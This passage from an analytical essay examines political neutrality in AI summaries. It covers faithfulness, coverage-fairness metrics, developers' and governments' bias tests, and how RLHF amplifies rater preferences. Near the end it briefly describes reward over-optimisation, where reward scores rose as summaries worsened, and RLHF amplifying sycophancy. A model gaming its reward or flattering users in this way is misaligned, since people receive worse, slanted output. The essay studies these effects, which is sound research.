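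### How far faithfulness goes

One reply is that these faults can be explained without discussing values, because a summary should be faithful to its source and most of them are failures of faithfulness. On this view, one doesn't need a theory of inductive risk to see why it is wrong to call a drug safe when the source does not. The problem may also be shrinking. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the claim that language models have largely solved summarising, but says the claim rests partly on the observation that their summaries contain fewer invented statements than those written by people.

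The reply succeeds for much of what Peters and Chin-Yee found. They judge summaries by faithfulness, and we can fault an added recommendation or an unsupported claim of safety by that standard without appealing to values. Most of the models they tested did worse when told to be accurate, which shows that giving a model the right standard does not ensure that it meets it.

Checking for accuracy would not catch the bias in the care record summaries. Rickman calls accuracy a necessary but not sufficient condition for using such models, and his results support this. A checker who compared the woman's summary with her record line by line would find nothing false in it. The bias appears only when her summary is compared with the man's. Mahajan (2026), writing about AI summaries of public consultations, makes a related criticism that tools that look for invented statements examine the quality of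 the output, not whether it represents what people contributed. Such a check would also miss the softened testimony that concerns The Scholarly Kitchen.

A defender of faithfulness might say that a summary must not leave its reader with a false impression, even if every statement in it is true. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a comparable demand of scientific theories. She held, according to Jingyi Wu's notes on her paper, that a theory needs one justification for its truth and another for its significance, because evidence of truth alone does not give us the "whole truth". By this stricter standard of faithfulness, "health complications" is unfaithful because it leads a care manager to underestimate how ill the woman was.

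The stricter standard is better, but a checker applying it must again rank what is important. Every summary leaves readers with some false impressions, if only about the source's length or how carefully it was worded, so the checker has to decide which ones matter. This is usually possible for a care record, because the people who use it agree on what it is for, but often not for the shelter report. An opponent of the closure would call summary A misleading for omitting the 120 residents, and a supporter would call B misleading for omitting the crime figure. Both apply the rule that a summary must not mislead, but they disagree about which omission breaks it. Such disagreements lead some people to conclude that political neutrality is impossible, though even they may think that some summaries come closer to it than others.

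## The view that neutrality can be defined and approximated

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think that AI systems can approximate political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, but cannot fully achieve it. They argue that the ideal rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. No point between left and right is neutral, because being a moderate is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. The technical obstacles include biases among the people who produce a model's training data and rate its outputs. Outputs are also partly random, so even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted answer.

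Some of these arguments apply less to summaries than to opinions. If someone asks a model whether the city should close the shelter, it has to take a position or avoid taking one, whereas a summariser can report what both sides think without choosing a position between them. But it still has to divide limited space between the sides, and people on each side may object to how it does so.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the more hopeful half of their argument from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Replacing "axe" with "close" makes summary C of the shelter report less slanted, and we can see this without knowing what a summary with no slant would look like. They think it is worth getting closer to neutrality, partly because neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. They concede that it has drawbacks. For example, treating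 the sides alike can let in misinformation if one side's sources are less reliable.

### Eight approximations, and which of them suit a summary

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques at three levels: a single output, all the outputs of one system, and all the systems that people use. They mostly have political questions in mind, but each technique has a rough equivalent for summaries.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Applied to the shelter report |
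|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Giving no answer | Decline to summarise it |
| Output | Avoidance | Giving a related answer that sidesteps the question | Describe the report's topic but not its content |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Give each side's case |
| Output | Output transparency | Describing the bias of an answer alongside it | Note that the summary leads with crime |
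| System | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike when details of the user or topic change | Treat a left-wing and a right-wing council alike |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Send A to supporters of closure and B to opponents |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's overall biases | Publish how the summariser usually tilts |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Let readers compare several summarisers |

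Refusal and avoidance are of little use to someone who wants a summary. Reflective neutrality is worse, because two neighbours reading about the same vote would learn different facts and might not know it. Diversity only helps people who read several summaries of the same article, which largely defeats the purpose of a summary.

Reasonable pluralism looks more promising, but a faithful summary can only include the viewpoints that its source contains. If the newspaper interviewed the council and none of the residents, the model cannot supply the residents' case. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and John Rawls, the philosopher who introduced the idea, deliberately left that word vague.

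Uniform neutrality is the easiest to test. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x the input, and K and L two sets of details about the user or the topic. Rickman's study of care records tested this, with K and L as the two genders. A political version could swap the parties' names in a news report and compare the summaries. Fisher and colleagues accept that a system can be uniform and still give biased answers.

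Both kinds of transparency disclose the slant to the reader without removing it. Disclosure takes few words, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can still influence people who know about the bias.

They also tested ten models to see which output-level techniques the models already used. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 69% of the time, and took a side without disclosing a bias in 21% of its responses. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and when two people checked a small sample, the agreement rate was only 75%. All the test inputs were questions, so the results don't show how the same models would divide up a summary.

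### One text: keep its slant or remove it

A usable standard for summaries has to be more specific than any of these techniques. When there is only one source text, the main choice is whether to keep its slant or remove it.

Suppose a campaign group distributes a leaflet about "the council's heartless decision to throw 120 people onto the street". If the standard is to keep the slant, the summary should be about as hostile to the council as the leaflet, but if it is to remove the slant, the summary might say that the council has voted to close a shelter housing 120 people.

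The first standard is faithful to the author, which serves readers who want to know what the author thinks. A council member who asks what the campaigners are distributing needs to hear that they are angry. The second helps readers form a view independently of the author, which matters more to someone who only wants to know what happened at the council. So when a summary has a definite purpose, that purpose will often determine which standard to use.

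The standards also differ in how easy they are to check. A checker can tell whether a summary keeps its source's slant by comparing the two texts. Checking whether the summary has removed the slant requires some idea of what zero slant would be, and Fisher and colleagues think no such neutral point exists. In practice, the checker can look for loaded words and for facts in an odd order, though flat wording can be a slant too.

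A summariser cannot remove every slant from a text. If a leaflet never mentions crime, a summary that adds crime figures is no longer faithful to it. The summariser can at most mention that the leaflet doesn't discuss crime, which requires knowing that crime is relevant.

Attribution lets a summary report an opinion without endorsing it, as in "The campaigners call the decision heartless." This works well for opinions that the author states openly, but less well for a news report whose slant comes from the order of its facts, because there is no phrase to attribute.

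### Eighteen comments in six sentences

With many source texts, there are at least three standards for dividing space between the sides, and they can give quite different results.

Suppose the council invites comments on closing the shelter and receives 18, of which 12 are for closure and 6 against. The supporters make two distinct arguments between them, about crime and cost. The opponents make four: that 60 replacement beds are too few, that spring is too late, that residents would lose touch with a nearby clinic, and that people sleeping on the street would cost the city more in the end. The summary has six sentences, each presenting an argument for one side.

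| Standard | Sentences for closure | Sentences against | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional representation | 4 | 2 | Two of the opponents' arguments disappear |
| Equal representation | 3 | 3 | One of the opponents' arguments disappears |
| One place for each distinct argument | 2 | 4 | All six arguments appear, but the minority gets most of the space |

Proportional representation gives each side the same share of the summary as it has of the comments. It treats a comment rather like a vote, because it assumes each person should count equally. Here the supporters get four sentences for two arguments, so the summary has to repeat them or add detail. The standard also favours organised campaigns. If the supporters' campaign persuades another 18 people to send in the same letter, they will have 30 of the 36 comments and five of the six sentences, without giving the council a new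 reason.

Equal representation gives each side the same space, however many people support it. The underlying value is fairness between positions, and the rule stops a majority from crowding out its opponents. But the result depends on how many sides there are. If three of the opponents actually want a smaller shelter, they could claim to be a third side, and each side would then get two sentences. Fisher and colleagues also warn about "both-sidesism", where presenting opposing perspectives equally makes a less credible one look as respectable as its rival.

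The third standard gives each distinct argument one place, however many people made it. It suits a council that wants reasons rather than a poll, and it rests on the judgment that a good point deserves attention even if only one person thought of it. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how to count the arguments. "Too few beds" and "too late" could be a single complaint about the replacement plan, which would leave the opponents with three arguments instead of four. People who know the rule in advance also have a reason to split their arguments as finely as they can.

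A summary written in the model's own words can avoid part of this conflict. It can open with "Twelve of the 18 comments supported closure" and then state each argument once, so that the number shows how many people were on each side and the rest of the summary covers their reasons. This seems to me better than any of the three standards alone, at least for a public consultation, though some readers will still remember the four objections and forget the number.

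### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Researchers first measured this kind of fairness by proportional representation. Dash and colleagues did early work on it in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), as did Shandilya and colleagues around the same time. Both groups studied extractive summaries, in which it is easy to tell which post each sentence came from.

In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) think proportional representation is the wrong measure when source texts repeat one another. In their example, 67% of a product's reviews are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while the other 33% are negative and are split evenly among four topics. A proportional summary has to mention one of the positive topics twice. They also point out that language models can write "most" or "a few" to convey how common a view is,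 without giving it more sentences.

Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks whether a source text has the same chance of being reflected in the summary whichever side it is on. The calculation starts with a set of source texts D and a summary S. Each text dᵢ has a label a, such as "for" or "against", which takes one of K possible values. Dₖ is the set of texts with label k. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple sentences sⱼ that each state one fact, and the researchers then filter out sentences that repeat one another. Another model estimates p(dᵢ, sⱼ), the probability that text dᵢ supports sentence sⱼ. For long texts it does this in chunks of 100 words and takes the highest value. The coverage of side k is the average of these probabilities over all its texts and all the sentences:

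> p(d, s | a = k) = (1 / (|Dₖ| × |S|)) × Σ p(dᵢ, sⱼ), summing over every dᵢ in Dₖ and every sⱼ in S

Here |Dₖ| is the number of texts with label k and |S| the number of sentences. The overall coverage p(d, s) is the same average over all the texts in D. Equal Coverage is then the average gap between each side's coverage and the overall figure:

> EC(D, S) = (1 / K) × Σₖ |p(d, s) − p(d, s | a = k)|

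Zero means that every side has the same coverage, and higher values mean less fairness.

To apply the score to the 18 comments, suppose each comment makes one argument. Six supporters mention crime and six mention cost. Two of the opponents' four arguments appear in two comments each, and the other two appear in one each. Let p(dᵢ, sⱼ) be 1 when comment dᵢ makes the argument in sentence sⱼ, and 0 otherwise. In the summary that gives each argument one sentence, every comment supports exactly one of the six sentences, so coverage is 1/6 on both sides and the score is 0.

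The summary with equal representation has to repeat one of the supporters' arguments, which leaves five distinct sentences after filtering. If it drops an argument that only one opponent made, coverage is 0.20 for supporters and 0.17 for opponents, and the score is about 0.017. The proportional summary drops both of the arguments that appeared in only one opponent's comment and repeats two sentences, so coverage is 0.25 for supporters and 0.17 for opponents, and the score rises to about 0.042.

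So Equal Coverage favours the third standard here, but it isn't the same standard. A three-sentence summary that mentioned crime, one of the opponents' two-comment arguments and one of their single-comment arguments would also score 0, because it covers half the comments on each side, even though it leaves out three of the six arguments. A summary does well on Equal Coverage when people on either side have the same chance of finding their own point in it, even if that chance is low.

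A single summary can also be unbalanced by accident. To find out whether a system leans the same way over and over, Li and colleagues propose a second measure, Coverage Parity. It uses a whole collection G of source sets and their summaries. For each text, c(dᵢ) is p(dᵢ, s) − p(d, s), where p(dᵢ, s) is the average of p(dᵢ, sⱼ) over the sentences of its summary. A positive c(dᵢ) means that the summary covers this text more than the average text in its set. Cₖ collects these differences for every text in G with label k, and E(Cₖ) is their average:

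> CP(G) = (1 / K) × Σₖ |E(Cₖ)|

If a summariser leans towards supporters in one consultation and opponents in the next, the differences tend to cancel and the score is near 0. If it always leans towards supporters, the differences add up, and the sign of E(Cₖ) shows which side benefits.

Coverage Parity can miss a bias towards majorities, though. In the proportional summary above, the supporters' comments are about 0.028 above average and the opponents' about 0.056 below. Suppose a second consultation is the mirror image of the first, with 12 comments against closure and 6 for, and the summariser again favours the larger group. Pooled over both consultations, each side's average difference is exactly 0, so the summariser gets a perfect score for Coverage Parity despite underrepresenting the minority both times. Equal Coverage is 0.042 in each consultation and would detect the bias, so it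 makes sense to report both measures.

Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with proportional representation by asking people to judge summaries on which the two differed, and report that Equal Coverage came closer to the participants' idea of fairness. The test was small and apolitical, using 25 sets of eight Amazon reviews. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) has since adopted both measures. Both measure only coverage, so a sentence counts as covering the opponents' argument even if it reports the argument sneeringly or appears at the very end of the summary.

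### What developers and governments specify

AI companies have mostly defined neutrality for conversations about politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, on five kinds of bias:

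- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering the sides asymmetrically
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Asymmetric coverage is the kind of bias most relevant to summaries. OpenAI defines it as selectively emphasising one perspective, or omitting others, when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for one side. OpenAI notes that it can occur even when each fact is correct. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0 for bias, which fits the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree.

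OpenAI doesn't describe any summarising task in this test. It estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Those responses presumably include summaries, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them. A grader can also only notice an omission by comparing a summary with its source.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same topic from opposing political perspectives. It counts a model as even-handed if it helps both sides equally well, so a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, with another Claude model as the main grader. The test covers nine types of task, and the seven that Anthropic names include persuasive essays,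 stories and jokes but not summaries. It could easily be adapted to summaries by giving a model two opposing articles of similar length and quality and comparing how much of each argument its summaries keep. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

The American government has gone further and written neutrality into its contracts. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The other is "ideological neutrality", under which models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.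 This ban on intentional encoding would not cover a summariser that puts crime first because of an accident of training.

The order lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle partly by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and evaluations, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. In December 2025, the budget director issued procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies may ask vendors for the results of the vendors' own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

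In a footnote, Vought expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. That expectation is reasonable for a security team with a shared purpose, but it would be a poor guide for an agency that uses the same model to condense thousands of public comments on a proposed rule.

Agencies are now turning the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped the reference to DEI from its June 2026 draft clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It has since issued a clause for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The Pentagon followed with its own guidance in October 2026. Contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a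 written notice about an output that appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. This process might work for a model that lectures its users, but it is less suited to summaries, where each output can look acceptable and the slant only becomes visible across many of them.

### Who chooses the standard

One objection is that the choice of standard is itself contested. Supporters of closing the shelter would prefer the 4:2 summary and opponents the 2:4 one, and both could defend their preference on principle. The federal rules raise the same problem on a larger scale. Axios, in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), observed that the order's definition of political bias leans towards the government's own position on contentious issues, including DEI.

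Fisher and colleagues largely accept the objection. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings as a food label shows sugar content, and they admit that deciding who sets the criteria "is itself a political decision". A government could require labels that favour the ruling party. Independent organisations might do better, but they have little money and usually depend on companies' cooperation.

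The best reply is that people can check a summary against a declared standard. If the council announces that its summary will give each distinct argument one place, an opponent whose argument is missing can point to the comment that made it. A supporter who objects to the 2:4 split can see where it came from and argue against the rule instead of accusing the summariser of bad faith. Without a declared standard, the supporter can only complain that the summary feels unfair. Rudner wanted scientists to be similarly precise about their value judgments.

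Declaring the standard before the comments arrive also helps, because the council does not yet know which side will have more people or more arguments. A council that expects a well-organised campaign in its favour can still guess that proportional representation will suit it, but it will have to follow the same rule in the next consultation, when the campaign may be against it.

Checking also has limits, because someone has to decide which comments are "for" and which arguments are distinct, and two honest checkers may disagree. These standards also govern only space, so a summary can keep to 3:3 and still put one side first or describe the other as "complaining". A declared standard therefore makes a summariser accountable for some of its choices but does not make it neutral. Most people who paste 18 comments into a chatbot do not name a standard, so the division of space depends on the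 model's training.

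## What raters teach a model when they compare summaries

The best-documented case of such training is still the 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. Its models were small by present standards, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and developers have since changed parts of the method. But the paper describes the posts, the raters, their instructions and their disagreements in enough detail for readers to examine what the raters taught the models.

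### Quarrels told by one side

Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The researchers started with about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169. They used only forums that a general reader can follow, removed some topics such as suicide, and required the user's summary to be 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. More than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships, and about two thirds came from that forum and those for relationship advice, dating and break-ups combined. The rest covered topics such as embarrassing mistakes, personal finance and dog training. None of the 29 forums was about politics or news, although posts in a general forum such as AskReddit can be about anything.

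So the raters can seldom have seen a dispute like the one over the shelter, but they did see a great many quarrels, and it is easy to assign blame by accident when summarising a quarrel. Suppose a woman writes that she read her boyfriend's messages, that he found out, and that he shouted at her. One summary reads "My boyfriend shouted at me and I don't know whether to stay." Another reads "I read my boyfriend's messages, he shouted at me, and I don't know whether to stay." Both are faithful, but the first puts him in the wrong and the second spreads the blame. A rater who thinks that reading a partner's messages is a betrayal will find the first summary incomplete, while one who thinks that nothing excuses shouting may find the extra detail irrelevant. Neither needs to be thinking about blame, because both will feel they are judging what the post is mainly about.

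*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reprints two summaries of the same post from OpenAI's data. The post's writer is dating a married man. One summary says that he still lives with his wife, and adds an unclear sentence about what friends see when they look at the writer. The other says that he is separated from his wife but still lives with her, and that none of the writer's friends are supportive. All 22 raters chose the second summary.

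The word "separated" makes the author look much better, so the rater could have voted out of sympathy. The vote could equally reflect the obscure sentence, which would put off a rater with no opinion about the affair. A model trained on this pair receives the same training signal whichever reason the rater had.

### Teaching raters the researchers' standard

The researchers shaped the raters' judgments as well as collecting them. They hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, and started each one on a paid training course. For some of the practice comparisons, raters learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers dropped those who were too slow or disagreed with them too often at this stage. The others had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. The researchers kept measuring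 their agreement and dismissed the weakest performers.

Twenty-one raters answered an optional survey that asked about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not about politics. About 62% were women, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, none was over 59, and most had a university degree.

The instructions define a good summary as a shorter text that "has the essence of the original", and list six qualities in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Clarity therefore ranks above accuracy. The researchers told raters that "there aren't hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

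Two of the six qualities affect slant, because they require a summary to serve the same purpose as the post and have the same style. The researchers chose to keep the slant of the source text rather than remove it. A rater who followed the instructions would side with whoever had written the post and mark down an even-handed summary of an angry complaint. That makes sense for a forum where people ask for advice in their own voice, but less sense for journalism. When the raters later scored summaries of news articles, the researchers asked them to care less about matching the article's intent.

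One comparison in the paper shows how much the instructions leave open. A bride-to-be writes that she is dreading a trip to look at wedding dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridesmaids. Summary A says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, which covers both problems but slightly misstates the first. Summary B says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out half the post. Neither mentions that her mother left. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example because it was hard. The raters split over how to weigh accuracy against coverage, which is a value judgment but not one that divides people politically.

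### Noise, taste or values

The paper reports agreement for several groups. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Who is compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Raters with researchers, on summaries from one starting model | 77% |
| Researchers with each other, on the same summaries | 73% |
| Raters with each other, in the training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other, on comparisons they had discussed | about 95% |

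Raters seem to agree with the researchers more often than the researchers agree with one another, but the margins of error (2 points for agreement between raters and researchers, 4 for agreement among researchers) are wide enough to explain the gap.

As the discussion of the clear-standard view explained, an agreement rate in the low seventies fits two different explanations. Individual judges may be making independent mistakes about which summary is better, or a majority and a minority may have different tastes. A further result from Stiennon and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When they took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If all disagreement is error, 72% agreement implies that every judge is right 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time and would match a single researcher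 about 78% of the time, which is close to what they found. The taste explanation predicts the same number, because the arithmetic is identical.

The 95% figure is more informative, because discussion helps when someone has misread a post or overlooked a line, but much less when two people firmly want different things. Townspeople could discuss the shelter summaries all evening without getting near 95% agreement. So a second look could probably settle most of the disagreement between researchers. The evidence is limited, though, because these colleagues had written the standard together, and some of them may have given way.

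Better data could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show raters the same pair of summaries again a month later and treat reversed choices as noise. They could also check whether the same people keep siding with the minority and whether their politics predict it. The 2020 experiment could do little of this because the researchers usually collected one judgment per comparison, to cover more comparisons, and did not ask about politics.

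High agreement would not have ruled out slant either. The researchers selected and coached raters to match the researchers' own judgments, which removes individual quirks but also people who consistently see a quarrel differently. If the remaining raters all shared an assumption, such as that the person telling the story is probably right, they would agree with each other, and the agreement rates would not reveal the assumption.

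Gooding and Mansoor asked what a reward model learns from easy and hard comparisons. Using OpenAI's data, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one where raters agreed most, one where they agreed least, one with a mix of agreement levels, and one drawn at random. They trained a reward model on each set and measured how well its scores correlated with experts' ratings of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1. The high-agreement model tracked factual consistency best, at 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the mixed-agreement model. For relevance, meaning the selection of important content, the mixed-agreement model did better, at 0.74 compared with 0.51. The low-agreement model learned almost nothing about relevance (0.09).

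This is one small study, with a single model per training set, but the pattern is plausible. Raters can easily agree that a summary with an invented fact is worse, so a model learns accuracy from unanimous pairs. It seems to learn what matters partly from pairs on which some raters dissent, where raters' tastes and values can most affect the choice.

### From votes to scores

The reward model takes a post x and a summary y and outputs a number, r(x, y). Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible:

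> loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y₁₋ᵢ) ) ]

Here yᵢ is the summary the rater chose, y₁₋ᵢ is the other one, and E is the average over all comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. The loss is therefore small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the raters' choices.

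Slant depends on how the reward model treats disagreement among raters. If raters choose one kind of summary over another with probability p, the loss is smallest when σ(gap) = p, where the gap is the difference between the two kinds' scores. That makes the gap ln(p / (1 − p)). An even split gives a gap of 0, so the model learns no preference from a taste that half the raters share and the other half oppose. Even a narrow majority gives the kind it prefers a higher score.

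In the next stage, the summarising model writes summaries and training adjusts it towards a higher total reward:

> R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes summary y for post x. π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which had already learned to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Averaged over the summaries that the trained model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving, and the final models in the paper used 0.05.

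Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's output varied, and it stops the model from producing summaries unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the scores may be meaningless. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of these methods, notes that without a penalty the best strategy is to produce the single highest-scoring output every time, which ignores minority preferences.

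### How 55% can become 98%

At the usual settings, the penalty is a weak safeguard against exaggerating the raters' tastes. Suppose the starting model uses some feature, such as mentioning the author's feelings first, half the time, and raters favour it in 55% of pairs of summaries that are otherwise equally good. The gap in reward is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

The model that maximises R gives each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). This multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55. Odds of 1 to 1 become 55 to 1, so the model uses the feature in about 98% of its summaries.

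The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is smaller than the gain in reward. Moving from 50:50 to 98:2 adds about 0.6 nats of divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), and a penalty of 0.05 per nat takes 0.03 off the reward. The move adds about 0.10 to the reward, because nearly half of the summaries gain the extra 0.20. The final models in the paper had moved 14 nats (the larger one) and 18 nats (the smaller one) from their starting points, so 0.6 would have been a small part of the total.

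The result depends heavily on β. The researchers' runs included penalties of 0.35 and 0.10 as well as 0.05, and the same calculation gives the following shares of summaries with the feature, always starting from half:

| Raters who favour the feature | β = 0.35 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 64% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 76% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the general form of this result. The ideal model weights each option by its share of the raters' votes raised to the power 1/β. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one option and β is 0.1, and the model chooses that option 99.9999% of the time.

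Whether this is bad depends on why the other 45% of votes differed. If they were mistakes, turning 55% into 98% corrects them, much as a majority vote would, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority can help for this reason. If they came from people with a different view of what matters, the training has almost erased that view. It would therefore be very useful to know how much of the raters' disagreement was noise.

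The calculation assumes that the pairs are equal in every other respect, that the reward model has learned the 55% exactly, and that training ran until no further improvement was possible. Any of these assumptions can fail in real training. A reward model may not learn such a small preference. Around 400 pairs that differ in the feature are needed to distinguish 55% from an even split with reasonable confidence, and a feature that seldom comes up in posts about dating may not have that many among the paper's roughly 65,000 comparisons. The feature may also compete for space with others that raters care about more, such as stating the author's question.

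The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, under light training, a behaviour shifts most when the starting model already shows it about half the time. If the model mentions feelings first in only 1% of summaries, the same fifty-five-fold increase in the odds brings that to about 36%. If it never does so, no amount of reward will make it start. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the related point that the penalty carries the starting model's biases into the final one. A slant in the finished summaries can therefore come from the raters, from the Reddit users whose summaries the model first imitated, or from the vast body of text it was trained on before that, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which.

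Too much training can also make summaries worse. When the researchers trained models much harder to score well on an earlier reward model, the scores kept rising but human raters liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores predicted worse summaries.

### Two tastes that models did learn

Raters' preference for length is close to a real example of the 55% lean. When they compared two summaries from the same starting model, they chose the longer one 54% of the time for the smaller model and 57% for the larger. After training, the models wrote longer summaries, near the top of the permitted range. This tendency carried over to news articles, which the models had not trained on, where the larger model's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for its starting version.

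Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its starting version. This doesn't cleanly demonstrate the arithmetic, because longer summaries also cover more, and raters had good reason to want coverage. The reward model also exaggerated the raters' preference for length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

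The other preference comes from an earlier experiment by much the same team. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters choose the best of four summaries, and trained models on 60,000 such choices. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source text but skipped irrelevant openings. The researchers had not designed them to copy. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some raters apparently used copying as a quick check for accuracy, since a copied sentence is hard to get wrong.

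The raters liked the result better than summaries written by people. The researchers did not, and reported that the raters had judged quality differently from how they wanted the model to judge it. When choosing among four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the raters only 46% (guessing would give 25%). This is the clearest case of a model learning a consistent taste from its raters that no one had asked for. Such a taste need not express any view about the world, and this one was just a way of getting through the work. It would still have affected summaries of a dispute, since copied sentences keep the source's wording.

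OpenAI coached and monitored raters in 2020 in response to the copying problem, and its next project dealt with length in the same way. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarise whole books, mostly novels, in stages. They told raters to treat each summary's length as a budget and to choose the summary that used it better. Under this rule, they found that length had no significant effect on judged quality. So developers can remove an unwanted preference fairly easily once they have noticed it. These two were easy to notice because a computer can count characters and copied phrases.

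The 2021 guidelines are less helpful about importance, which they don't define. They state that everything in the summary should be important and that nothing more important should be missing. Raters of these summaries still agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, perhaps because a novel's plot usually makes clear what matters, or because some summaries were plainly bad.

The paper prints summaries of one test book that was not a novel, Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best-rated summary written by a person covers his upbringing, his marriage and his path to the White House, at least in the long extract printed. The best-rated one written by a model trained on comparisons covers his presidency, including the economy, the healthcare law, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden. A reader's preference would depend on whether they were more interested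 in the man or his government. The guideline would not help a rater choose between the summaries, and the rater's opinion of Obama might well influence the choice.

### When the rater is another model

Developers now often use direct preference optimisation, which skips the 2020 procedure's separate reward model and trains the summarising model directly on the comparisons. It makes the chosen summary more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. This is simpler to run, but the ideal result is the same, so the amplification arithmetic still applies.

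The rater may also be a language model. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), Google's PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries of the same kind of Reddit posts, and gave a probability rather than a plain choice, such as a 70% chance that the first is better. The paper argues that the usual yes-or-no labels leave out this information and amplify any bias they contain. It instead scales each comparison's influence by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the favoured summary is better. A 95% judgment gets 0.9 of full influence, and a 55% judgment gets 0.1.

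Slocum and colleagues propose a different correction, which adds a separate reward for variety. In principle, it can make the model produce each kind of summary in proportion to the raters' votes, but quality dropped when they tuned it to do this, and an intermediate setting worked best.

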